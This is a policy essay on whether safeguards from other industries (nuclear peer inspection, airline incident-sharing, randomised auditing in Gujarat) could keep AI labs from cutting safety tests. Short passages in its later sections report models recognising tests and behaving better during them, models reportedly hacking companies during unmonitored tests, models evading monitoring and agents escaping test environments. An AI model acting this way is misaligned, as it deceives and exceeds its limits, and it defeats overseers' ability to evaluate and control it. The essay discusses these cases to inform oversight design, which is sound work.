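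INPO had less influence at first. Some members challenged it during its first five years, according to a 2011 presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Senior executives reviewed the organisation and gave it more authority.

### How much credit INPO deserves

The industry's record has improved greatly since then. INPO reports that in the early 1980s the typical plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have produced at full power and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, the typical plant produced over 91%, and most plants had no automatic emergency shutdowns. Workers' radiation doses and industrial accidents had both fallen by a factor of seven.

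It is hard to know how much of this to credit to INPO. Every company joined at about the same time, so there are no similar American plants without peer inspection for comparison. The NRC was also regulating the same plants throughout, and their operators were gaining experience. The electricity deregulation that Hausman studied may have helped too, but only from the late 1990s and at about half of reactors.

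The figures also come from INPO and measure common problems rather than the rare catastrophe INPO exists to prevent. A plant with fewer emergency shutdowns is probably better run, but nobody can directly observe whether the risk of a meltdown has fallen by the same proportion.

Recent results have been more mixed. NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), part of which INPO wrote, reports near-record performance in 2024. But emergency shutdowns had risen in late 2023 and early 2024, and the industry was struggling to meet its goal of halving serious failures from their 2021 level. The inclusion of these problems is mildly reassuring about INPO's honesty, since an organisation interested only in publicity would probably have left them out.

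Peer inspection by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) probably made nuclear plants safer, because the inspectors were knowledgeable and the companies had strong reasons to listen to them. However, most of the evidence is a plausible explanation of how inspection worked, not a measured effect. INPO also might not have worked without the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Joseph Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet" even though he considered INPO highly successful in his book about it.

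*Changing Business as Usual* gives an example of what can happen when self-regulation isn't backed by a credible threat of government intervention. In 2004, the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Four years later, after banks such as Bear Stearns had badly underestimated the risk of falling house prices, the agency's chairman ended the programme and called it "fundamentally flawed".

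It is also unclear how well peer inspection would work between close competitors. When the nuclear industry founded INPO, regulation limited competition between its members. Many of them now compete to sell electricity and still share safety information, which they have promised not to use for commercial advantage. But none of them can win customers by finishing a safety check before the others, as a firm in a release race can.

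### Airlines that share their near misses

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team brings together competing airlines, aircraft makers and the FAA. It studies accidents and pooled incident data, looks for common causes and recommends changes.

Pooling incident reports helps because the warning signs of a crash can be too rare for one airline to recognise. Suppose a confusing cockpit alert causes a near miss once in every 200,000 flights. An airline with 100,000 flights a year will see this about once every two years and may treat it as a fluke. Ten such airlines pooling their reports will see it about five times a year.

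An airline will share its mistakes only if it doesn't expect to suffer for it, so the FAA has tried to avoid punishing honest errors. The FAA gave this reason in a document published by NHTSA (2016), and credited the approach for the team's results. But its inspectors do ask whether each airline has considered the risks that the team identified, and can watch an airline more closely if it hasn't, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety*.

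The FAA reports that the risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. This slightly exceeds the goal two national commissions set in 1997 of cutting the accident rate by 80% in ten years. GAO warned in 2000 that, if the accident rate stayed the same, growth in air traffic could raise the number of fatal commercial accidents to nine a year by 2007.

But flying was getting safer anyway. Werfelman (2024) reports in *Steady Improvement* that the risk of dying on a scheduled passenger flight has fallen by about half every ten years for five decades. If US airlines had done no better than that trend, 50% of the original risk would have remained in 2008, but the FAA's figure implies that only 17% did. The team can take credit for at most the difference between the two.

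Even that may be too generous, because the commissions set their goal soon after two deadly crashes in 1996, of TWA Flight 800 and ValuJet Flight 592, according to AVweb's *Some Say FAA Safety Goals Achieved*. Governments tend to appoint commissions after bad years, and the years that follow usually look better even if nothing has changed. If the FAA's starting level includes those crashes, luck would explain part of the fall.

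Chance matters a great deal when crashes are this rare. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) measures risk in "full planeload equivalents". A crash that kills everyone on board counts as 1, and one that kills a quarter of them counts as 0.25. The 65 accidents in its data add up to 13.9 planeloads in 23 years, or 0.6 a year. One more crash that killed everyone on board would have added the equivalent of about 20 months of average risk.

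Other safety measures took effect in the same period, including an FAA rule that made airlines fit systems that warn pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. The team supported this change, but the law required airlines to install the equipment whether or not they shared any data. A better test would compare accident types the team worked on with types it didn't, or airlines that joined the data-sharing programme early with those that joined late.

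### Auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors comes from an experiment that Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Gujarat required many polluting plants to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. If a plant broke the limits, the regulator could close it or cut off its water and electricity.

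On paper, this system had everything the original Responsible Care lacked. But each plant chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported bad news could expect to lose the customer. New York's emissions stations had the same problem.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, the researchers describe how they randomly divided 473 plants into two groups for two years. One group kept the old system. For the other group, the researchers made four changes:

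- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant had no choice.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements soon afterwards, without telling the auditor beforehand which ones.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. At least 52% of plants therefore broke the limit and were reported as complying. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, as one would expect if they were inventing numbers.

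The new system made auditors 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limits when it wasn't. Auditors who worked in both groups were more honest under the new rules, which suggests that incentives mattered more than the auditors' character or skill.

Plants' emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system than under the old one, mainly because the dirtiest plants polluted less. This fits the regulator's practice of saving its harshest penalties for extreme violations, which gave those plants the most to fear from an honest report.

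This is much stronger evidence than the studies of Responsible Care because the plants were randomly assigned to groups and couldn't choose their own. However, most of the changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Assigning auditors at random, for example, might have achieved little without the repeat measurements. The result also depends on Gujarat's regulator, since better audits would have had less effect in a state that ignored them.

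### Why some checks worked

Independence alone doesn't make an auditor reliable. Gujarat's old auditors belonged to neither the plants nor the government, and they still filed false reports. The experiment there suggests that it also matters who chooses and pays the auditors and whether anyone repeats their work. The same questions apply to the outside auditors that AI companies have promised to hire. INPO's members fund it, but each company's dues depend on how many plants it owns rather than on its grades, and a company can't switch to a more lenient inspector.

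Auditors must also measure the right thing. Responsible Care's auditors could have been honest and still had no effect on pollution, because they checked management systems. Gujarat's auditors measured chimney emissions. INPO's inspectors review management too, but they also watch staff run the plant and consider results such as workers' radiation doses.

Penalties seem to work best when someone can use them without destroying the arrangement. Expulsion was the chemical association's only serious threat, and a trade association that expels a large member loses that member's dues and its own influence over the member. Antitrust law also limits how far competitors can punish one another. By contrast, a nuclear insurer can raise a premium slightly and has a financial reason to do so. King similarly concludes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that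 effective programmes rely on impartial checks and on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation.

The value of secrecy is harder to judge. Airlines and nuclear plants share embarrassing information partly because it stays within the industry, but King and Lenox argue that self-regulation needs informed outsiders. These ideas are compatible if different people receive different kinds of information. An airline can report a pilot's honest mistake in confidence, while a regulator sees the results of a required inspection. INPO, for example, keeps its grades from the public but reports serious dangers to the NRC.

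The airlines' approach depends on firms wanting to fix the problems they share. No airline gains from a confusing cockpit alert, so an airline that finds one has little to lose by telling the others. A firm in a release race may gain a lot by skipping a test, and it is unlikely to report that it did. Shared data could still help such firms learn which tests find the most dangerous defects, but getting them to run those tests would require inspectors they can't choose and a penalty larger than the reward for releasing first.

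## Which safeguards AI labs have and which would transfer

As of December 2026, neither US federal law nor the EU's AI Act generally requires a lab to get a public authority's approval before releasing a model. The existing safeguards are a mix of voluntary promises, disclosure laws and occasional government intervention. Whether they can stop a lab in a release race from cutting its safety tests depends on whether they cover every serious rival, whether they require evidence of safety or only a delay before release, and what happens to a lab that ignores them.

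### Early access for the US government

In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US government test their models before release, with the usual restrictions on the models' behaviour reduced or removed. Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted similar terms in 2024. According to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, the testing is voluntary and focuses on hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons.

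President Trump signed a broader executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. Under the order, the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", who get it early to help protect critical infrastructure.

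The 30-day period seems to be a compromise. An earlier draft allowed 90 days and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The FDA had a medical reason for its two-month rule on Covid-19 vaccines, but the order contains no comparable reason to expect an AI model's dangerous abilities to appear within 30 days, and some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities reportedly took longer to appear.

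A lab can refuse to take part, and the order rules out using the scheme as a licensing system. The scheme also has no penalty for releasing a model that did badly in the tests. Legal commentary on Mondaq suggests that participation may be almost compulsory in practice, because a lab that refuses risks damage to its reputation and closer scrutiny from national security officials.

In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework that officials had drawn up under the order. Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, because labs could otherwise train their models to pass. Secrecy about the procedure is harder to justify, because labs then can't tell whether their rivals face the same demands.

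The government also has powers that don't depend on the order. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, called the result a licensing system in practice.

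Export controls have legal force, but this action applied to one company. Officials also had not published a standard for safety evidence that Anthropic or its rivals could work towards. A lab is unlikely to test more to avoid this kind of intervention if it doesn't know what would satisfy the government.

### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on 29 September. It is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed on dates for these commitments in December.

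By 31 December, each company is supposed to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. It should also aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

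A company could meet all these deadlines without running any extra tests. It could also choose a lenient auditor, as polluting plants in Gujarat did before the experiment there. If auditors check only whether a company has teams and procedures, they may have as little effect as the auditors who certified chemical companies' management systems.

Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. But at the signing, the vice president stressed that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

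### The European Union and California

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The strictest duties cover models that pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must test these models, partly by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must also reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

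A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs the code's safety chapter must send the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks before putting the model on the market, and usually has to involve independent evaluators. However, the company doesn't need the office's approval and decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but the Act's duties still apply to companies that don't sign.

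Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to withdraw a model. A 3% fine equals about 11 days' revenue, so the threat of withdrawal may matter more to a large lab.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report on each new model by the time they release it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and send the state summaries of the risks from using models internally.

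SB 53 legally requires a lab to follow its own safety framework, but the lab still chooses what the framework promises. A lab with a rival close behind can weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than a day's revenue for the smallest company subject to the main duties.

| Device | Does it bind all rivals? | Evidence or waiting time? | Penalty |
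|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | No, it is voluntary | Up to 30 days of government access | None |
| Export-control action | No, it applied to one company | No published standard | Legal penalties for defying it |
| White House Accord | No, only six companies signed | Neither, but it requires audits and internal standards | None |
| EU AI Act | Yes, if they sell in the EU | Evidence from tests, with no fixed pass mark | Fines and withdrawal from the market |
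| SB 53 | Only large developers within California's reach | Publication of evidence, judged against the lab's own framework | Up to $1 million per violation |

Of these, the EU AI Act most resembles the safeguards that worked in other industries, because it covers foreign companies and carries a serious penalty. But a lab that wants to release quickly can still argue that a shorter set of tests is enough.

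### What the labs have proposed

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international system for slowing AI development. The petition had more than 1,200 signatures, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The signatories wrote that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording.

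In Kim and colleagues' model, the trap is that no company can slow down alone. That claim is convenient for a company that wants to keep going, and it's too strong. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI slowed its frontier training in August, and the company paused training again in September. More plausibly, a lab can pause alone for weeks but not for a year.

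*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI progress. In November, he proposed more detailed principles for legislation. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), these include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators with employee-like access, and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development.

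Karpf (2026) agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial racing is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. A slowdown could help the leader stay ahead, so the leader's proposal deserves some suspicion even if the argument for it is sound.

OpenAI's proposal is more specific about what to measure. On 22 November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that labs adopt common limits based on "perplexity", which measures how well a model predicts text and is lower for better predictions. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely next fragments of text. Labs often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which also falls as predictions improve.

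Perplexity measures a model after pretraining on large amounts of text but before reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If these losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

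Under the proposal, labs wouldn't cross the first limit until they were good enough at monitoring what their models do. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supported the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the agreement.

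Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss alone would be a poor basis for a limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports his main examples in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss could stop GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

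Kaplan also thinks labs could change their training to make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. If a rule limited only pretraining, labs might do more reinforcement learning instead, which he considers riskier. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track the model's overall ability, its skill at evading monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

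Each lab currently measures loss on its own private code, so the figures aren't comparable. An independent body could fix this by testing every lab's models on the same hidden text. The lack of a penalty for breaking the agreement is a bigger problem, because a lab could gain by doing so secretly.

Publishing the figures could intensify the race. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging that publication gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that can see a rival close behind drops most of its precautions. Publication is safer if the labs have already agreed on what they will do when the race is close.

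### The antitrust question

Competitors that agree to hold back products risk breaking antitrust law, because cartels also hold back products to raise prices. The main US antitrust statute, the Sherman Act, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a concern for safety may not excuse such an agreement.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI labs would be making a similar argument if they agreed to delay their models and defended the agreement on the grounds that racing is dangerous.

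An agreement to do more testing should be easier to defend under competition law than an agreement to release later. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler to avoid competing on exhaust cleaning beyond what the law required. That agreement held back a technology that would have helped the public. A common test for dangerous hacking ability would instead help protect the public, as long as each lab remained free to run better tests and choose its own release date.

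Pachocki's proposal may reduce the legal risk by having each lab adopt the limits individually. A company doesn't break this part of the Sherman Act by deciding independently to slow down. But courts can infer an agreement from what rivals say and do, and Altman and Brockman called for a commitment that "every frontier lab should be willing to make".

Labs could ask the US Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular agreement. Even if the department said it would not, private plaintiffs could still sue for triple damages. A law that imposed the limits would avoid most of the problem because the labs wouldn't need an agreement. Antitrust risk therefore gives labs a strong reason to ask for legislation, but it does little to justify refusing to share test methods or accept outside evaluators.

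### Why AI is harder to regulate than vaccines or aircraft

The FDA could ask vaccine companies to count infections and side effects. AI labs have no agreed equivalent measure. Testers can estimate how often a model succeeds at hacking tasks, but nobody knows what score would show that an AI agent is safe to leave unsupervised for a week. A regulator could require labs to run certain tests now, but it would struggle to justify a pass mark for every danger.

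Some models can also recognise tests and may behave better during them. This resembles Volkswagen's emissions-cheating software, except that a model could learn the behaviour without anyone at the lab intending it. Surprise inspections are less useful if the model can tell an inspection from ordinary work. Testers therefore need to study records of real use as well as test results, and preferably the model's internal activity too.

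Approval before sale would also come too late to prevent harm during development. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had hacked three companies during tests that ran without the safety monitoring used on public versions. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI says that published tests may not represent how labs actually use their models. A rule should therefore apply before a lab gives a powerful new model internet access or uses it widely, even if the lab never plans to sell it.

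Models also change much faster than aircraft. At Google DeepMind's autumn pace of four models in seven weeks, a 30-day review would leave two or three of its models under review at once. A regulator could review a family of models together, but it would have to notice when a supposedly small update made a large difference. Legislation can take years, as Amodei (2026) argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, so a law that gave a technical body the power to update the tests would be better than one that specified them.

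### Which safeguards would transfer

Experts seem to think safeguards could help with racing in particular. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 AI experts about harms over five years. On average, they gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophe if organisations and governments continued as they were. With practical safeguards, their estimate was no higher than 10%. These are opinions, and they don't show which safeguards would reduce the risk.

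Approval before sale would transfer best to narrow dangers that testers can measure, such as hacking ability. The classified tests under the June order could become the basis for such approval if participation were compulsory and officials could delay a release after a bad result. Requiring approval for AI safety in general would be premature, because officials would have to rely on the labs' own experts, as the FAA did with Boeing, and their approval might make a model look safer than anyone knew it to be.

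A waiting period is much easier to enforce, but it guarantees very little about the testing. Thirty days could help if testers had full access throughout and could extend the period when they found something serious. If they had to share one capped connection, much of that time could be wasted. One advantage of a fixed wait over a deadline for officials is that nobody gains by finishing the tests early.

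Peer inspection would be hard to copy directly. The leading AI labs share a reputation, as nuclear companies do, which gives them a reason to inspect one another, but an inspector from a rival lab could learn valuable trade secrets. Independent evaluators working inside the lab offer much of the same expertise without the conflict of interest.

Shared incident reports should transfer well for accidents that no lab wants, such as an AI agent escaping its test environment. A lab has little to gain from letting a rival repeat the mistake, since the public may blame the whole industry. OpenAI proposed common reporting procedures in *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026). Labs, like airlines, would report more candidly if regulators didn't punish honest mistakes.

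Third-party auditing is the most promising safeguard to copy because it has the best evidence, and labs can keep working while auditors examine their records. The accord already requires the companies to hire auditors, but to get the benefits seen in Gujarat, an independent body would have to assign the auditors, pay them from a common fund and have someone else repeat a sample of their checks. The auditors should also examine test results, dropped tests and logs of the model's behaviour, not just whether the lab has a safety team.

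Repeating a check on an AI model will be harder than repeating one on a chimney, because the model may behave differently the second time. But an auditor can establish fairly reliably whether a lab ran a test it promised to run, who saw the result, and whether the lab released the same version it tested. These checks alone would make it much riskier for labs to take shortcuts in secret.

### Would rules help less careful developers?

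Opponents of binding rules argue that such rules would slow careful labs while rivals elsewhere carried on. Trump withdrew an earlier version of the June order amid concerns that it could hurt American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* raises the same objection to compulsory government tests and adds that the tests could help large companies keep out developers of open models.

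This concern is reasonable, especially if the new leader would be less careful and the first-mover reward is large. A rule that made American labs twice as careful could leave users worse off if it shifted the market to a foreign developer that barely tested its models. That developer might also publish its model for anyone to download, which would make later restrictions hard to enforce.

How much of their lead American labs would lose depends on the rule. If they are six months ahead and each new model has to wait 30 days before release, their lead falls to five months. Later releases don't shrink it further, because the labs can keep developing new models during each wait. A cap on capability would reduce the lead far more. If labs had to stay below a limit for a year, a rival that kept its pace would catch up after six months and then move ahead.

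Competition from abroad is a strong reason to oppose a long freeze that only American labs observe, but it gives little reason to oppose a short review or independent audits.

A country can also require foreign companies to follow its rules if they want to sell there. The EU AI Act already does this, although it is much easier to enforce against a company with European customers than against an anonymous website offering a free download. The United States kept its standard for Covid-19 vaccines after Russia registered a vaccine with much less evidence, and American companies still produced successful vaccines quickly.

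Limits that last long enough for a foreign rival to catch up would require an international agreement. The agreement would need inspections, because each country would have a reason to break it secretly.

Testing rules can limit the burden on smaller developers. SB 53 applies its main duties only to companies above a revenue threshold, and a government could pay for tests from a common fund. But small companies can also build dangerous models, so one with an exceptionally capable hacking model should face the same tests for that ability as a large company.

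### What a lab can do alone

A lab can adopt many useful practices without waiting for its rivals, especially those that cost money but don't delay a release by much:

- It can set a minimum testing period before it knows when a rival will release, and require its board to approve any reduction.
- It can publish the dated testing log proposed earlier, leaving out details that would help attackers.
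- It can hire an auditor for several years and pay the fee into a separate account in advance, so that it can't withdraw the money after a bad report.
- It can keep monitoring switched on during internal tests, and isolate a model much more strictly when a test requires its safeguards to be off.
- It can give outside reviewers non-public evidence and let them publish their disagreements.

Anthropic has already shared non-public information with an outside reviewer. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic gave METR a draft of its internal review and answered more than two dozen questions about its February 2026 risk report. METR tried to indicate where non-public evidence had informed its conclusions. This lets readers better judge a lab's argument without seeing all of its confidential information, though Anthropic's participation was voluntary.

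Other practices need several labs to take part. A lab gains little from reporting incidents in a common format if nobody else uses it, and a common test set can't show which models are more dangerous if only one lab runs it. Labs can start on both now with fairly little antitrust risk. Coordinated delays and capability limits are legally riskier, and each lab would also need a way to verify that the others were complying.

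A government is necessary when a lab might refuse to cooperate or stands to gain a lot by cheating. It can stop an unsafe release, set fines that exceed the reward for being first, and give auditors a legal right to see records. It can also protect labs from antitrust claims and negotiate with other countries. But it would need enough technical staff of its own to recognise when a lab's evidence is inadequate, and managers willing to back those staff when a delay becomes expensive.
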